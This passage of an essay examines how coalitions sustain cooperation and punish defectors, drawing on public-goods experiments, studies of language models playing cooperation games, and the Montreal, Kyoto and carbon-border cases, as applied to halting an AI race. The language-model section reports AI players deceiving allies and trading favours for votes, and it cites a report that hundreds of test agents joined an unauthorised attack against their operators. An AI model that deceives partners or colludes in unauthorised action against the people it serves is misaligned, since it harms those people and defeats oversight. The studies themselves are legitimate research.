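| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, contributions fell over the ten rounds in almost every city. With punishment, they held steady or rose, but their levels differed widely between cities. Herrmann and colleagues found at least weak statistical evidence that punishment increased contributions in 11 cities, and no significant change in the other five.

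In these experiments people could not leave a group that punished. In a 2006 study in Science, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let participants choose between a community whose members could sanction one another and one without sanctions. Participants were averse to sanctions at first, but over time the entire population moved to the community that had them and cooperated strongly there.

Free riders joined the cooperators and behaved like them, which is close to what Ammann hopes a coalition can achieve. The payoffs from Herrmann's experiment suggest why someone would move. A member earns 32 tokens a round in a community where everyone contributes and 20 in one where nobody does, and hardly anyone needs punishing once everyone contributes.

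However, each community kept the benefits of its own project, so these were club goods. People who stayed behind could not share in the other community's success or attack it. Those who moved gave up only their freedom to contribute less, whereas a developer that joins a halt gives up its chance of winning the race.

### Punishment aimed at cooperators

In some of Herrmann's cities, participants also punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. Participants in Boston and Melbourne did very little of this, but those in Muscat and Athens punished generous members about as harshly as free riders. Participants contributed less in cities with more of this antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 cities.

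Revenge is one likely reason people punished cooperators. Participants never learned who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that the high contributors were responsible. Across the cities as a whole, people who received more punishment in one round punished cooperators more in the next. Herrmann and colleagues consider other motives, such as a desire to do better than everyone else or resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad.

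Antisocial punishment weakens cooperation because a free rider who expects to be punished for contributing a lot, as well as for contributing little, has less reason to change. Low contributors gave more after being punished in all but one of the cities, but the increase was statistically significant in only 11. The increase was smallest where cooperators were also punished.

Antisocial punishment was more severe in cities in countries where the rule of law is weak and people are more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal sanctions work better alongside effective legal institutions than as a replacement for them. These are correlations among students in 16 cities, and they may not carry over to governments. If they do, a coalition of states that punishes defectors risks retaliation, because it would have no court or police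 force above it.

### Who pays for punishment

In Herrmann's game, a free rider grouped with three full contributors gains 12 tokens by keeping its contribution. Making free riding worse than contributing therefore takes five penalty points, which remove 15 tokens. If one contributor assigns all five, it ends the round with 19 tokens, while the other two contributors have 24 each.

Suppose the free rider then contributes fully in the next round. Each of the three contributors gains 8 tokens, which more than covers the 5 that the punisher spent. The other two gain the same 8 without spending anything on punishment. Each contributor would therefore rather let another do the punishing, and if all three wait, nobody does it. Economists call members who contribute but leave the punishing to others second-order free riders. States face this problem with trade penalties, which also hurt the country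 that imposes them.

Punishment can also destroy the gains from cooperation. Each penalty point destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. Full cooperation raises the group's total by 48 tokens a round, so 12 penalty points a round would cancel the gain. Punishment makes a group better off only if the threat usually deters defection without being carried out.

In the experiments, people often paid to punish anyway. Herrmann and colleagues think that anger at unfairness and exploitation probably motivated them. Anger may be a less reliable motive for a government or company that weighs what it would lose by imposing each sanction, so a coalition would want an arrangement in which members gain more from punishing than they lose.

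*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) describes such an arrangement in a model of human evolution. People meet in groups of 18. Those willing to punish defectors first send a signal, at some loss of fitness, and punish only if enough others have signalled too. If too few have, they still bear that loss but don't take on the defectors alone. The loss has to be large enough that nobody benefits from signalling and then leaving the punishing to others.

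The model also assumes that the total cost of punishing a defector falls as the number of punishers grows. In the main version, it halves each time that number doubles. If cooperating has a cost of 1 and punishing one defector alone has a cost of 1.5, two punishers would each bear a cost of 0.375 (0.75 in total), and four would each bear about 0.09 (0.375 in total).

Suppose punishment requires four punishers and a group has exactly four. Cooperating takes 1 point from the member who does it and gives the group 4 points in total. In the first round, each punisher spends points to signal and to help penalise the 14 other members, and ends about 3 points down. After that, nearly everyone cooperates, and each member, including the punishers, gains roughly 2.4 points a round. The punishers have a net gain by the third round, and a group lasts 25 rounds on average.

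None of the four punishers gains by leaving the punishing to the other three, because if one stops, too few remain for punishment to continue, and the one who stopped loses the benefits of cooperation along with everyone else. In a group with a fifth punisher, any one of them could stop without consequences. The model therefore settles into a mixture of people who punish and people who don't. Boyd and colleagues found that second-order free riders could replace the members who cooperate only after being punished, but couldn't drive out the punishers.

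Punishers still have difficulty spreading when they are rare. If groups form at random, most of them are the only punisher in their group and lose payoff by sending a signal that nobody answers. They can spread if they meet each other slightly more often than they would by chance, as reciprocators can in Axelrod and Hamilton's calculation. Boyd and colleagues used a relatedness of 0.07, their rough estimate for human foraging groups. If two, three or four punishers were enough to act, they then spread from rarity when cooperation produced a benefit four times what the cooperator gave up, but not when the benefit was only twice as large.

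States and companies may find this easier than the people in the model, because they can choose their partners. They could agree to impose penalties only after a minimum number of members had signed, so that the first to sign would not have to act alone. This would also make each member's participation matter as long as membership stayed close to that minimum.

The weak point is the assumption that an outnumbered defector does little or no harm to its punishers. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014), a book chapter, states the objection in its title. In Herrmann's game, a free rider that spent 5 tokens on revenge would take 15 from the contributor that had punished it. The contributor, having already spent 5 tokens on punishing, would be down 20 and would need three rounds of restored cooperation, at 8 tokens each, to come out ahead.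 Repeated revenge would leave the contributor permanently worse off. A coalition facing a defector able to do it serious harm would have to count its losses from retaliation as well as from imposing sanctions.

Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, discuss a model by Hauert and colleagues that gives another way for punishment to spread when punishers are rare. In the model, some people leave the collective project and live by a solitary activity. When almost everyone in the project defects, people do better by leaving than by staying, so the defectors dwindle and cooperators can start again. A country in the AI race can only partly escape this way, because it can decline to build superintelligence but can't opt out of a catastrophe that another country causes.

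### When a defector can escape retaliation

Retaliation deters a defector only if there are later rounds that the defector cares about. Axelrod could hide the length of a match, but developers who expect the race to end with the first superintelligence think they can tell when the last round is near. They may have little to lose by defecting just before it, and expecting others to do so can undermine cooperation much earlier.

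Defection also has to be visible for retaliation to deter it. Axelrod's programs saw every move immediately, and Herrmann's students saw every contribution before deciding whom to punish. Suppose a defector facing tit for tat can hide its defection for several rounds, earning 5 points in each, then earns 1 point per round once it is caught. With a 0.9 chance of another round, it averages 28.7 points if it is caught after six rounds, slightly less than the 30 it would get by cooperating, and 30.9 if it is caught after seven. So a coalition can work with slow verification only if it catches a breach before the defector has gained enough to make up for the retaliation.

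Finally, no program in the tournaments could delete its opponents, and no student could stop the experiment and keep everyone's tokens. Suppose that a defector's first move might end the game and give it a prize worth 100 points. If the attempt fails, it faces the usual retaliation and earns 14. Defecting then beats the 30 points from cooperation, on average, if the chance of success is above about 19 per cent. For a prize worth 1,000, the threshold is below 2 per cent. A developer that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive strategic advantage faces a similar gamble, and the coalition can't deter it with penalties that would come only after it had won.

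## Language models playing with and against defectors

Since at least 2023, researchers have had large language models play the kinds of games that Axelrod's programs and Herrmann's students played. Ammann counts on AI systems as members of her coalition, and Krier wants AI agents to do the bargaining. These systems would have to keep agreements they could profit from breaking, and continue cooperating when some of their partners don't.

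### Alliances that nothing enforces

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, ran 1,136 games of a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret objective to capture two particular regions. The first to succeed wins alone. Players can attack, send troops to strengthen an opponent, or open a private conversation and make a deal. The rules don't enforce deals, so a player who breaks one has to worry only about how the others will react.

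Forty students and faculty members played 82 of the games, each against three AI players. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with only AI players. They used six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, ranging from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the much weaker GPT-4.1 Mini.

| | People | Average AI player | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counter-offer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
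| Promises kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations involving deception | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

The paper's abstract calls people "significantly less reliable partners" than AI players. The data support this only for the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five-point gap between people and the average AI player could easily be due to chance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its promises than the average AI player but also deceived more often. Another model judged deception by reading the players' private reasoning, so there is no deception figure for people. A player can keep its promises and still deceive, for example by honouring a non-aggression pact while hiding that it needs its ally's territory to win. A coalition that checks only whether members have kept their promises so far would miss this kind of deception.

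O'Neill and colleagues then changed the instructions of one AI player and tested it from 162 starting positions. With its original instructions, the player won 22.2 per cent of games and kept 71 per cent of its promises. Without any negotiation it won 12.3 per cent, so alliances helped it win. When told to deceive where necessary, it won 32.7 per cent but still kept 62 per cent of its promises. When told to stay with one partner, it kept 77 per cent of its promises but won no more games than with its original instructions.

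In this game, players gained by joining alliances and by betraying them. Not everyone can gain from deceiving, because four players competing for one victory can't win more than 25 per cent of games on average. The rules also make coalitions hard to sustain, since allies cannot share a victory. A developer who expects the first superintelligence to decide everything might see the AI race in a similar way. Games in which the whole group can gain are a better guide to the coalition Ammann has in mind.

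### Free riding, with and without reasoning

Early results from such games were mixed. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, groups of AI agents shared a resource such as a fishery, and only a small fraction of the models sustained it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes these failures mostly to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, so models that reason better might be expected to do better. Also in 2024, Vallinder and Hughes found that social norms could emerge over generations of agents when the more successful agents were copied.

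Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found something closer to the opposite. They adapted the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people moved to the community that had sanctions. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose a community with or without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. As in Herrmann's game, contributions grew by 60 per cent and the community's members shared the total equally.

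The study defines free riding as contributing five tokens or fewer. The four conventional models never did this, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, varied widely. OpenAI's o1-mini free rode in 69 per cent of its choices and o1-preview in 51 per cent. o3-mini free rode in 7 per cent of its choices at the low reasoning setting, 0 per cent at medium and 30 per cent at high. Most models played five games, but o1-preview and o3-mini at the high setting played only one each, so the evidence that reasoning itself leads to free riding is thin.

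By the final rounds of Gürerk's study, about 93 per cent of the human players were in the community with sanctions, but o1-mini chose that community only 28 per cent of the time. o1-mini earned about 40 tokens a round, compared with 47 for Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model that almost always chose sanctions. Free riding therefore left the defectors poorer, as supporters of coalitions would predict, but they didn't respond by joining the community with sanctions.

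The cooperative models also enforced their norms differently from people. Gürerk's participants punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while every model rewarded more than it punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understand deterrence. Rewards worked when nearly everyone was contributing anyway, but a defector that gains more by defecting than the others offer it for contributing would have little reason to stop.

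*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games that set individual gain against the common good, and recorded more than 50,000 decisions. When a game was played only once, the newer models nearly always defected, including those that answered without reasoning first. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

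Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, which in a one-off prisoner's dilemma means defecting, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal. The Tewolde result therefore shows that models given a selfish goal pursue it competently, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do without one. A government or company that sends an agent to negotiate will probably give it a selfish goal.

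### Rules that make selfish agents cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make it in a selfish player's interest to cooperate. In the table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the average payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after the more successful models have come to make up a larger share of the population.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After successful models spread |
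|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner for many rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with their past moves visible | 0.32 | not calculated |
| A mediator that can move on players' behalf | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts work by changing the payoffs. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract that makes any defector pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. If both defect, the payments cancel and each still gets 1. Each player therefore gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

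The last column shows that competition weeded out cooperators when there was no arrangement to support them. Encouragingly, the models that cooperated well came to dominate when they had a long-term partner, a mediator or a contract. However, the software carried out every contract automatically and no player could refuse to pay, and rival states have nothing comparable. Repeated play needs no enforcer, but the models cooperated much less when their partners kept changing, even though they could see how each new partner had behaved.

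### How many defectors a group can carry

Most studies so far have let defection arise by itself. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) mixed models with known habits in groups of five. Players received 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds, and most set-ups ran five times. When each model played only with copies of itself and could not communicate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed in every round, Grok 3 in 16 per cent of rounds and Qwen Plus in none.

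When one Qwen joined four Claudes and all five could talk, players contributed in 99.5 per cent of their turns, although no player could punish another. In mixed groups with both Qwen and Grok, those two models' contributions had fallen towards zero by the last round. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group without an enforcer can restrain one defector but not two.

Their other results make that rule doubtful. They compared mixed groups with and without an elected manager who could punish and reward. Removing the manager lowered the contribution rate by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every group that included Qwen, even the one without Grok. The rate hardly changed in the group with Grok and no Qwen. Which model defects and which models it plays with seem to matter as much as the number of defectors.

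The damage was also limited. Each of the five players accounts for 20 percentage points of the contribution rate, so even the largest fall was no more than one player would cause by stopping completely. The cooperators must mostly have kept contributing. They may have given only a little, because Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation.

Managers helped more with some defectors than with others. Under a manager, all-Grok groups contributed in every round, while all-Qwen groups had contribution rates between 56 and 76 per cent. When the manager's job carried a salary, five of the six models offered other players private favours in return for votes. Players honoured only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward, compared with 70 per cent of promises in the conquest game.

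In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the share of defectors much more thoroughly. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for either a selfish or a public-spirited player, then turned the strategies into code. They formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 players, varied the share of selfish players from none to all, and drew 200 groups for each mix. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

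In a game where everyone's contributions add up, groups using Claude's and GPT's strategies did well until about 60 per cent of players were selfish, and then their results collapsed. Gemini's groups avoided this collapse even when everyone was selfish, because Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated fairly often until the final round. In a second game, the group averts a disaster if at least half the players contribute. Claude's groups did well in this game with only about 40 per cent public-spirited players, while GPT's needed 45 per cent and Gemini's 50.

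Such groups can tolerate many free riders, as expected when a public good requires only a total or a threshold contribution. None of the games tested a weakest-link good, where one defector is enough to ruin the result. Groups also sometimes failed without defectors. When 64 public-spirited Gemini strategies shared a natural resource, they achieved only half the possible welfare.

A group that tolerates free riders may end up with more of them. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying, averaged over 100 simulations. Welfare is scaled from 0% for the worst possible outcome to 100% for the best.

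| Game | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding contributions | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Reaching a threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Sharing a resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups do better because some happen to contain no selfish players, and these groups earn enough for others to imitate them. If half of all users are public-spirited, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of them. With groups of 64, the chance is less than one in ten billion billion. Axelrod and Hamilton's reciprocators needed to cluster together for the same reason. Willis's players couldn't do this because they could neither identify nor exclude defectors. A coalition that chooses its members and monitors each of them should do better than these figures suggest.

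A cooperative coalition would need members that retaliate against defectors. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) matched small, freely available models against opponents programmed to be generous or exploitative in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary chat models often did not retaliate, which left them open to exploitation. Reasoning models tended to take short-term gains at the expense of long-term cooperation. Several of them reciprocated more after a brief reminder to maximise their total payoff over all rounds.

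### From AI players to states and companies

A short reminder can change a player's strategy, which is one reason not to read these games as forecasts of what governments will do. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), an extension of GovSim, agents could write rules, fine one another and exile members. How readily they sacrificed a member depended on how scarce fish were and on a single sentence in the instructions. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) warns against treating cooperation as a stable property of a model. A state's policy depends on voters, armed forces and officials who disagree with one another, as well as on its wording.

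Language models can also get similar results to people while behaving differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people captured 59 per cent of the available gains and AI agents 62 per cent, but GPT-4o bargained quite differently from the people. A model that matches people's results through different behaviour may not keep matching them when the stakes or the rules change.

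The games also leave out most of what makes the AI race dangerous. As in Herrmann's experiment, no player in the public-goods games could misreport a contribution or eliminate the other players, and none had investors who would punish it for slowing down. These experiments can show that a rule fails even under easy conditions, but a rule that works in them may still fail between the United States and China.

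Studies of language models are more direct evidence about AI agents that negotiate or work for states and companies, but cooperation among those agents can itself be dangerous. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test had joined an unauthorised attack in July. Agents can therefore form a coalition against the people they serve, and better cooperation among them would make such a coalition stronger.

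## Ozone and climate treaties

Most of the players in these games had to accept the rules, but no court can make a government sign a treaty, and a government that has signed can usually withdraw. Economists have worked out when a coalition can survive under those conditions, mostly by studying environmental treaties. These treaties are an easier test than the AI race, because a country that keeps polluting is free riding rather than racing. Even so, the first treaty to limit greenhouse gases largely failed, while the treaty on the ozone layer succeeded.

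### When a coalition of states is stable

Since nobody can enforce a treaty from outside, its members must want to keep it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines which treaties meet this condition. A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose ten states can each restrain their pollution. Restraint costs a state 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state that acts alone loses 2.5, so none does. A coalition acts only if each member's restraint benefits the members as a group by more than it costs. With three members that benefit is only 3, so a coalition needs at least four.

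| Size of coalition | Each member's gain | Each outsider's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

The coalition of four is stable. If a member leaves, the other three stop restraining themselves and the leaver's gain falls from 0.5 to 0. A fifth member would make the world better off, but joining would cut that state's own gain from 4 to 1.5. So the ten states end up with 26 out of a possible 65, and the six free riders each gain eight times as much as a member. Every state would rather be one of the six, so each has a reason to wait for others to sign.

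### Small coalitions where cooperation matters most

Changing the cost of restraint changes the size of the stable coalition, and in an unfortunate direction.

| Cost of restraint | Stable coalition | Total gain | Gain if all ten cooperate | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 | 20% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 | 40% |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 | 90% |

Nine states cooperate when there is little to gain from it, but only two do when there is most to gain. If restraint takes little sacrifice, it is worthwhile for two states even if no others join, so a third can leave knowing the other two will continue. If it takes a large sacrifice, it is worthwhile only if nearly every state takes part. The coalition then collapses if one member leaves, which gives each a reason to stay.

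Barrett reached a similarly bleak conclusion with two different models. When many countries share the resource, treaties achieve little more than states would by acting separately. In one model, the treaty's terms and membership depend on each other. In the other, states interact repeatedly and can punish a defector, but only with punishments they wouldn't prefer to call off when the time came.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this the "small coalition paradox" and finds stable coalitions of only two or three identical countries, however many countries there are. In his model, each country chooses how far to cut its emissions, and larger coalitions choose deeper cuts. To illustrate with numbers that fit his assumptions, suppose each unit cut gives every country a benefit of 1, and a country's cost is half the square of the amount it cuts. A country outside the coalition then cuts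 1 unit, while members of a coalition of four cut 4 units each. Each member gets 16 − 8 = 8 from the coalition's cuts. If one leaves, the other three reduce their cuts to 3 units each, and the leaver, who now cuts 1 unit, gets 9 + 1 − 0.5 = 9.5. In a coalition of two, each member gets 2 and would get only 1.5 by leaving.

### What penalties and entry rules change

An outsider in the ten-state example would lose 2.5 by joining, because it would give up 3.5 and gain 1 from its own restraint. A penalty above 2.5 for staying out therefore makes joining the better choice, whatever the size of the coalition.

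The coalition also has to be strong enough to impose that penalty. Suppose each of ten states saves 2.5 by staying out, and each member can take 0.5 from an outsider by restricting trade with it. Four members can take only 2, so nobody else joins. Six can take 3, so a seventh state joins, the penalty on the remaining three rises to 3.5, and soon all ten are in. A member that then left would lose 4.5 to save 2.5. The same ten states can therefore settle at four members or at ten, depending on whether the coalition gets past five.

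A minimum participation rule, under which a treaty takes effect only once enough states have ratified it, can help the treaty attract members. With penalties, a minimum of six states would be enough to bring in all the others.

Without penalties, the rule is much weaker. Suppose the treaty takes effect only if all ten states sign, in which case each gains 6.5. If one refuses, the other nine can still gain 5.5 each by going ahead without it, compared with 0 if they abandon the treaty. The state that refuses knows this and can expect to gain 9 by holding out. The threat to abandon the treaty is believable only in a coalition of four, because if one state left, the remaining three would do better to stop.

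Retaliation also limits penalties. Each member gains 1 from an outsider's restraint, so if the outsider can retaliate strongly enough that each member loses more than 1, the members would do better not to penalize it.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposes a club whose members all charge at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Unlike most punishers in the laboratory, members can profit from imposing this penalty. A small tariff lowers the price that foreign sellers receive, and Nordhaus's estimates suggest that this gain exceeds the harm the tariff does at home.

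He illustrates the incentive with the United States, assuming that the other rich countries have joined, the carbon price is $25 a tonne and the tariff is 4 per cent. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| **Total without tariffs** | **−1.2** | **7.0** |
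| Effect of tariffs | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| **Total with tariffs** | **35.5** | **−8.6** |

Without tariffs, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining, but with them it would gain $44.1 billion. Of that gain, $36.7 billion comes from its own tariffs on countries still outside, and would disappear as they joined. Joining would still be better than staying out by the remaining $7.4 billion.

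Nordhaus then simulated 15 countries and regions under four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. With no tariff, none of them joined at any carbon price.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all join | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% achieves all the potential gains |
| $25 | 18% | 3% achieves all the potential gains |
| $50 | 36% | 5% achieves nearly all the potential gains |
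| $100 | 72% | Even 10% doesn't bring everyone in |

Participation rose with the tariff. At a target carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 1 per cent tariff attracted nine of the 15 regions. At $50, a 6 per cent tariff attracted 13. At $100, most regions preferred to pay the tariff, which left so few members that the penalty became weak. With medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower when the club aimed for $100 than when it aimed for $50. A coalition that asks for too much can therefore achieve less than one with a modest rule.

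These results assume that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus would change trade law to forbid retaliation, but a country that rejects the club would have little reason to accept that change. He also rules out payments between members, because a majority could keep changing the shares at a minority's expense.

Iverson (2024) asks less of outsiders. In his version, countries in a second tier must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. The stable first tier is just the United States and the EU, which have an extra reason to cut emissions because other countries must partly match their carbon price. The arrangement achieves a third of the efficient reduction in emissions, or four and a half times the reduction countries would make separately.

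### Why Montreal succeeded and Kyoto didn't

Barrett's basic result fits the history of climate treaties better than that of the ozone treaty. Osmani and Tol point out that this kind of model can't explain a treaty with as many members as the Montreal Protocol. In the 1987 protocol, governments agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and together they have phased out almost all the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls.

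The Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997. High-income countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 to 5 per cent below 1990 levels, according to *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* in Issues in Science and Technology. The United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. Most of the remaining members met their targets, partly because Soviet industry had collapsed, but global emissions kept rising.

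| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with outsiders | Bans on trade in CFCs and some products containing them | No restrictions |
| Poorer states | Ten extra years and a fund to cover their added costs | No limits on emissions, and saleable credits for clean projects |
| Substitutes | Available or in development for most uses | No cheap replacement for most fossil fuels |
| Needed to take effect | 11 states with two thirds of world consumption | 55 states, including industrialised states with 55% of that group's emissions |

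The trade bans cut states outside the Montreal Protocol off from suppliers and customers in member states, so their firms couldn't profit by making CFCs for members that had stopped producing them. The fund made joining affordable for states that would otherwise have had to pay for new equipment themselves.

It is hard to tell how much the penalties contributed to the success, because restraint also cost unusually little. Manufacturers could sell substitutes to the same customers. American officials estimated that the United States would benefit from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, mainly because fewer people would get skin cancer. This is like a cost of restraint below 1 in the ten-state example, at which a state needs no treaty. The bans and the fund mattered most for states with less to gain.

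The Kyoto Protocol had penalties only for its members. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess, plus another 30 per cent, in the next period. It could avoid this penalty by withdrawing, as Canada did when it was far above its limit.

Kyoto's entry rule also gave Russia a lot of bargaining power. Minimum participation rules make each member's participation matter more, but they also let a member the treaty can't do without demand concessions. The United States produced about 36 per cent of the industrialised group's emissions in 1990 and Russia about 17 per cent, so after the United States refused to ratify, the treaty couldn't reach the required 55 per cent without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the EU had agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization.

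### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU now applies a weaker penalty than the one Nordhaus proposed. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism charges importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, electricity and hydrogen roughly what EU producers pay for their emissions. Importers can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad, net of rebates, so a low carbon price reduces the charge only slightly. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* lists China, India, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom among the countries whose carbon prices qualify.

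Nordhaus expected such charges to attract few members, because they apply only to the carbon in traded goods. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a border charge would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

The full phase began on 1 January 2026. According to Jones Day's *The CBAM Definitive Phase* (2026), importers can't buy certificates until 1 February 2027 and must first hand them over by 30 September 2027. The charge starts very low because the EU is withdrawing its own producers' free allowances gradually. S&P Global's *Europe's steel industry faces its 2026 reckoning with CBAM* (2026) puts the cut in those allowances at 2.5 per cent in 2026, nearly 50 per cent by 2030 and 100 per cent in 2034.

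At the certificate price of €75.36 for early 2026, the full charge on a tonne of steel whose production emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide would be €150.72, but the importer owes only 2.5 per cent of that, or €3.77. The Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel reports this calculation in *Экомито CBAM ударило по импорту и экспорту стали* and adds that importers without verified data face far higher charges. It also reports that EU steel imports fell from 8.2 million tonnes to about 7 million in the first quarter, though tighter import quotas were partly responsible.

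Other countries began to respond well before any payments were due. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, found that countries whose exports were more exposed to the charge were more likely to adopt carbon pricing after the EU announced its plans in 2019. ECO's *UE impulsiona fixação de preços do carbono além fronteiras* (2026) reports that Bruegel counted 12 countries that had started developing or applying a carbon price since 2021, including Brazil, India, Turkey and Vietnam. Some had already been considering one. Turkey, for example, first announced its intention in 2015, but its emissions trading regulation came into force only in August 2026, according to Hergüner Bilgen Üçer's *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026). Bruegel found the effect mostly among higher-income countries, since poorer ones often lack the institutions to run a carbon pricing system.

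Down To Earth's *EU carbon tariff could influence climate policies beyond its borders* describes a model from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that suggests how much these recruits matter. With a European carbon price of $100 a tonne and no border charge, global emissions fall by 305 million tonnes a year. Adding the charge raises the reduction to 399 million by discouraging production from moving abroad. If trading partners respond with carbon prices of their own, the reduction reaches 691 million, so their participation adds about three times as much as the charge alone. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would join, but China would do so only at a price below $20 a tonne.

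The EU is making its carbon border charge broader and easier to suspend. In December 2026 its negotiators provisionally agreed to add 417 products made largely of steel and aluminium from 2028. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) reports that this should raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion. Shah and Meijer's *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that the deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances". Some politicians already want to suspend the charge on fertiliser to help farmers. So far, the prospect of a charge has persuaded exposed countries to act, but the EU has yet to show that it will keep charging once its own buyers pay the full cost.

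### Catastrophes with a known threshold

The ten states gain a little from each act of restraint. Their incentives change if too little restraint causes a sudden catastrophe. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if states know where the threshold is, and the benefit of avoiding catastrophe is large enough, the threat of crossing it enforces the agreement.

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if the ten states keep the same costs but a catastrophe makes each of them lose 20 unless all ten restrain themselves. A state that stops restraining itself then saves 2.5 but loses 20, so it has no reason to stop as long as the others continue.

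Now suppose nobody knows how many states must restrain themselves to prevent the catastrophe, and every number from one to ten is equally likely. If every state is cooperating and one stops, the chance of catastrophe rises by only 10 percentage points. That state loses 2 on average from the added risk but gains 2.5 from ending its restraint, so it stops. The same is true for each remaining state, until none restrains itself and the catastrophe is certain.

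*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how uncertainty affects cooperation among people who could contribute money to avert a shared loss. Groups that knew the threshold, the total contribution needed to avert the loss, generally avoided it, even when they didn't know how large the loss would be. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Talking didn't solve the problem, because people pledged less than they had proposed and gave less than they had pledged, whereas proposals, pledges and contributions matched closely when the threshold was known.

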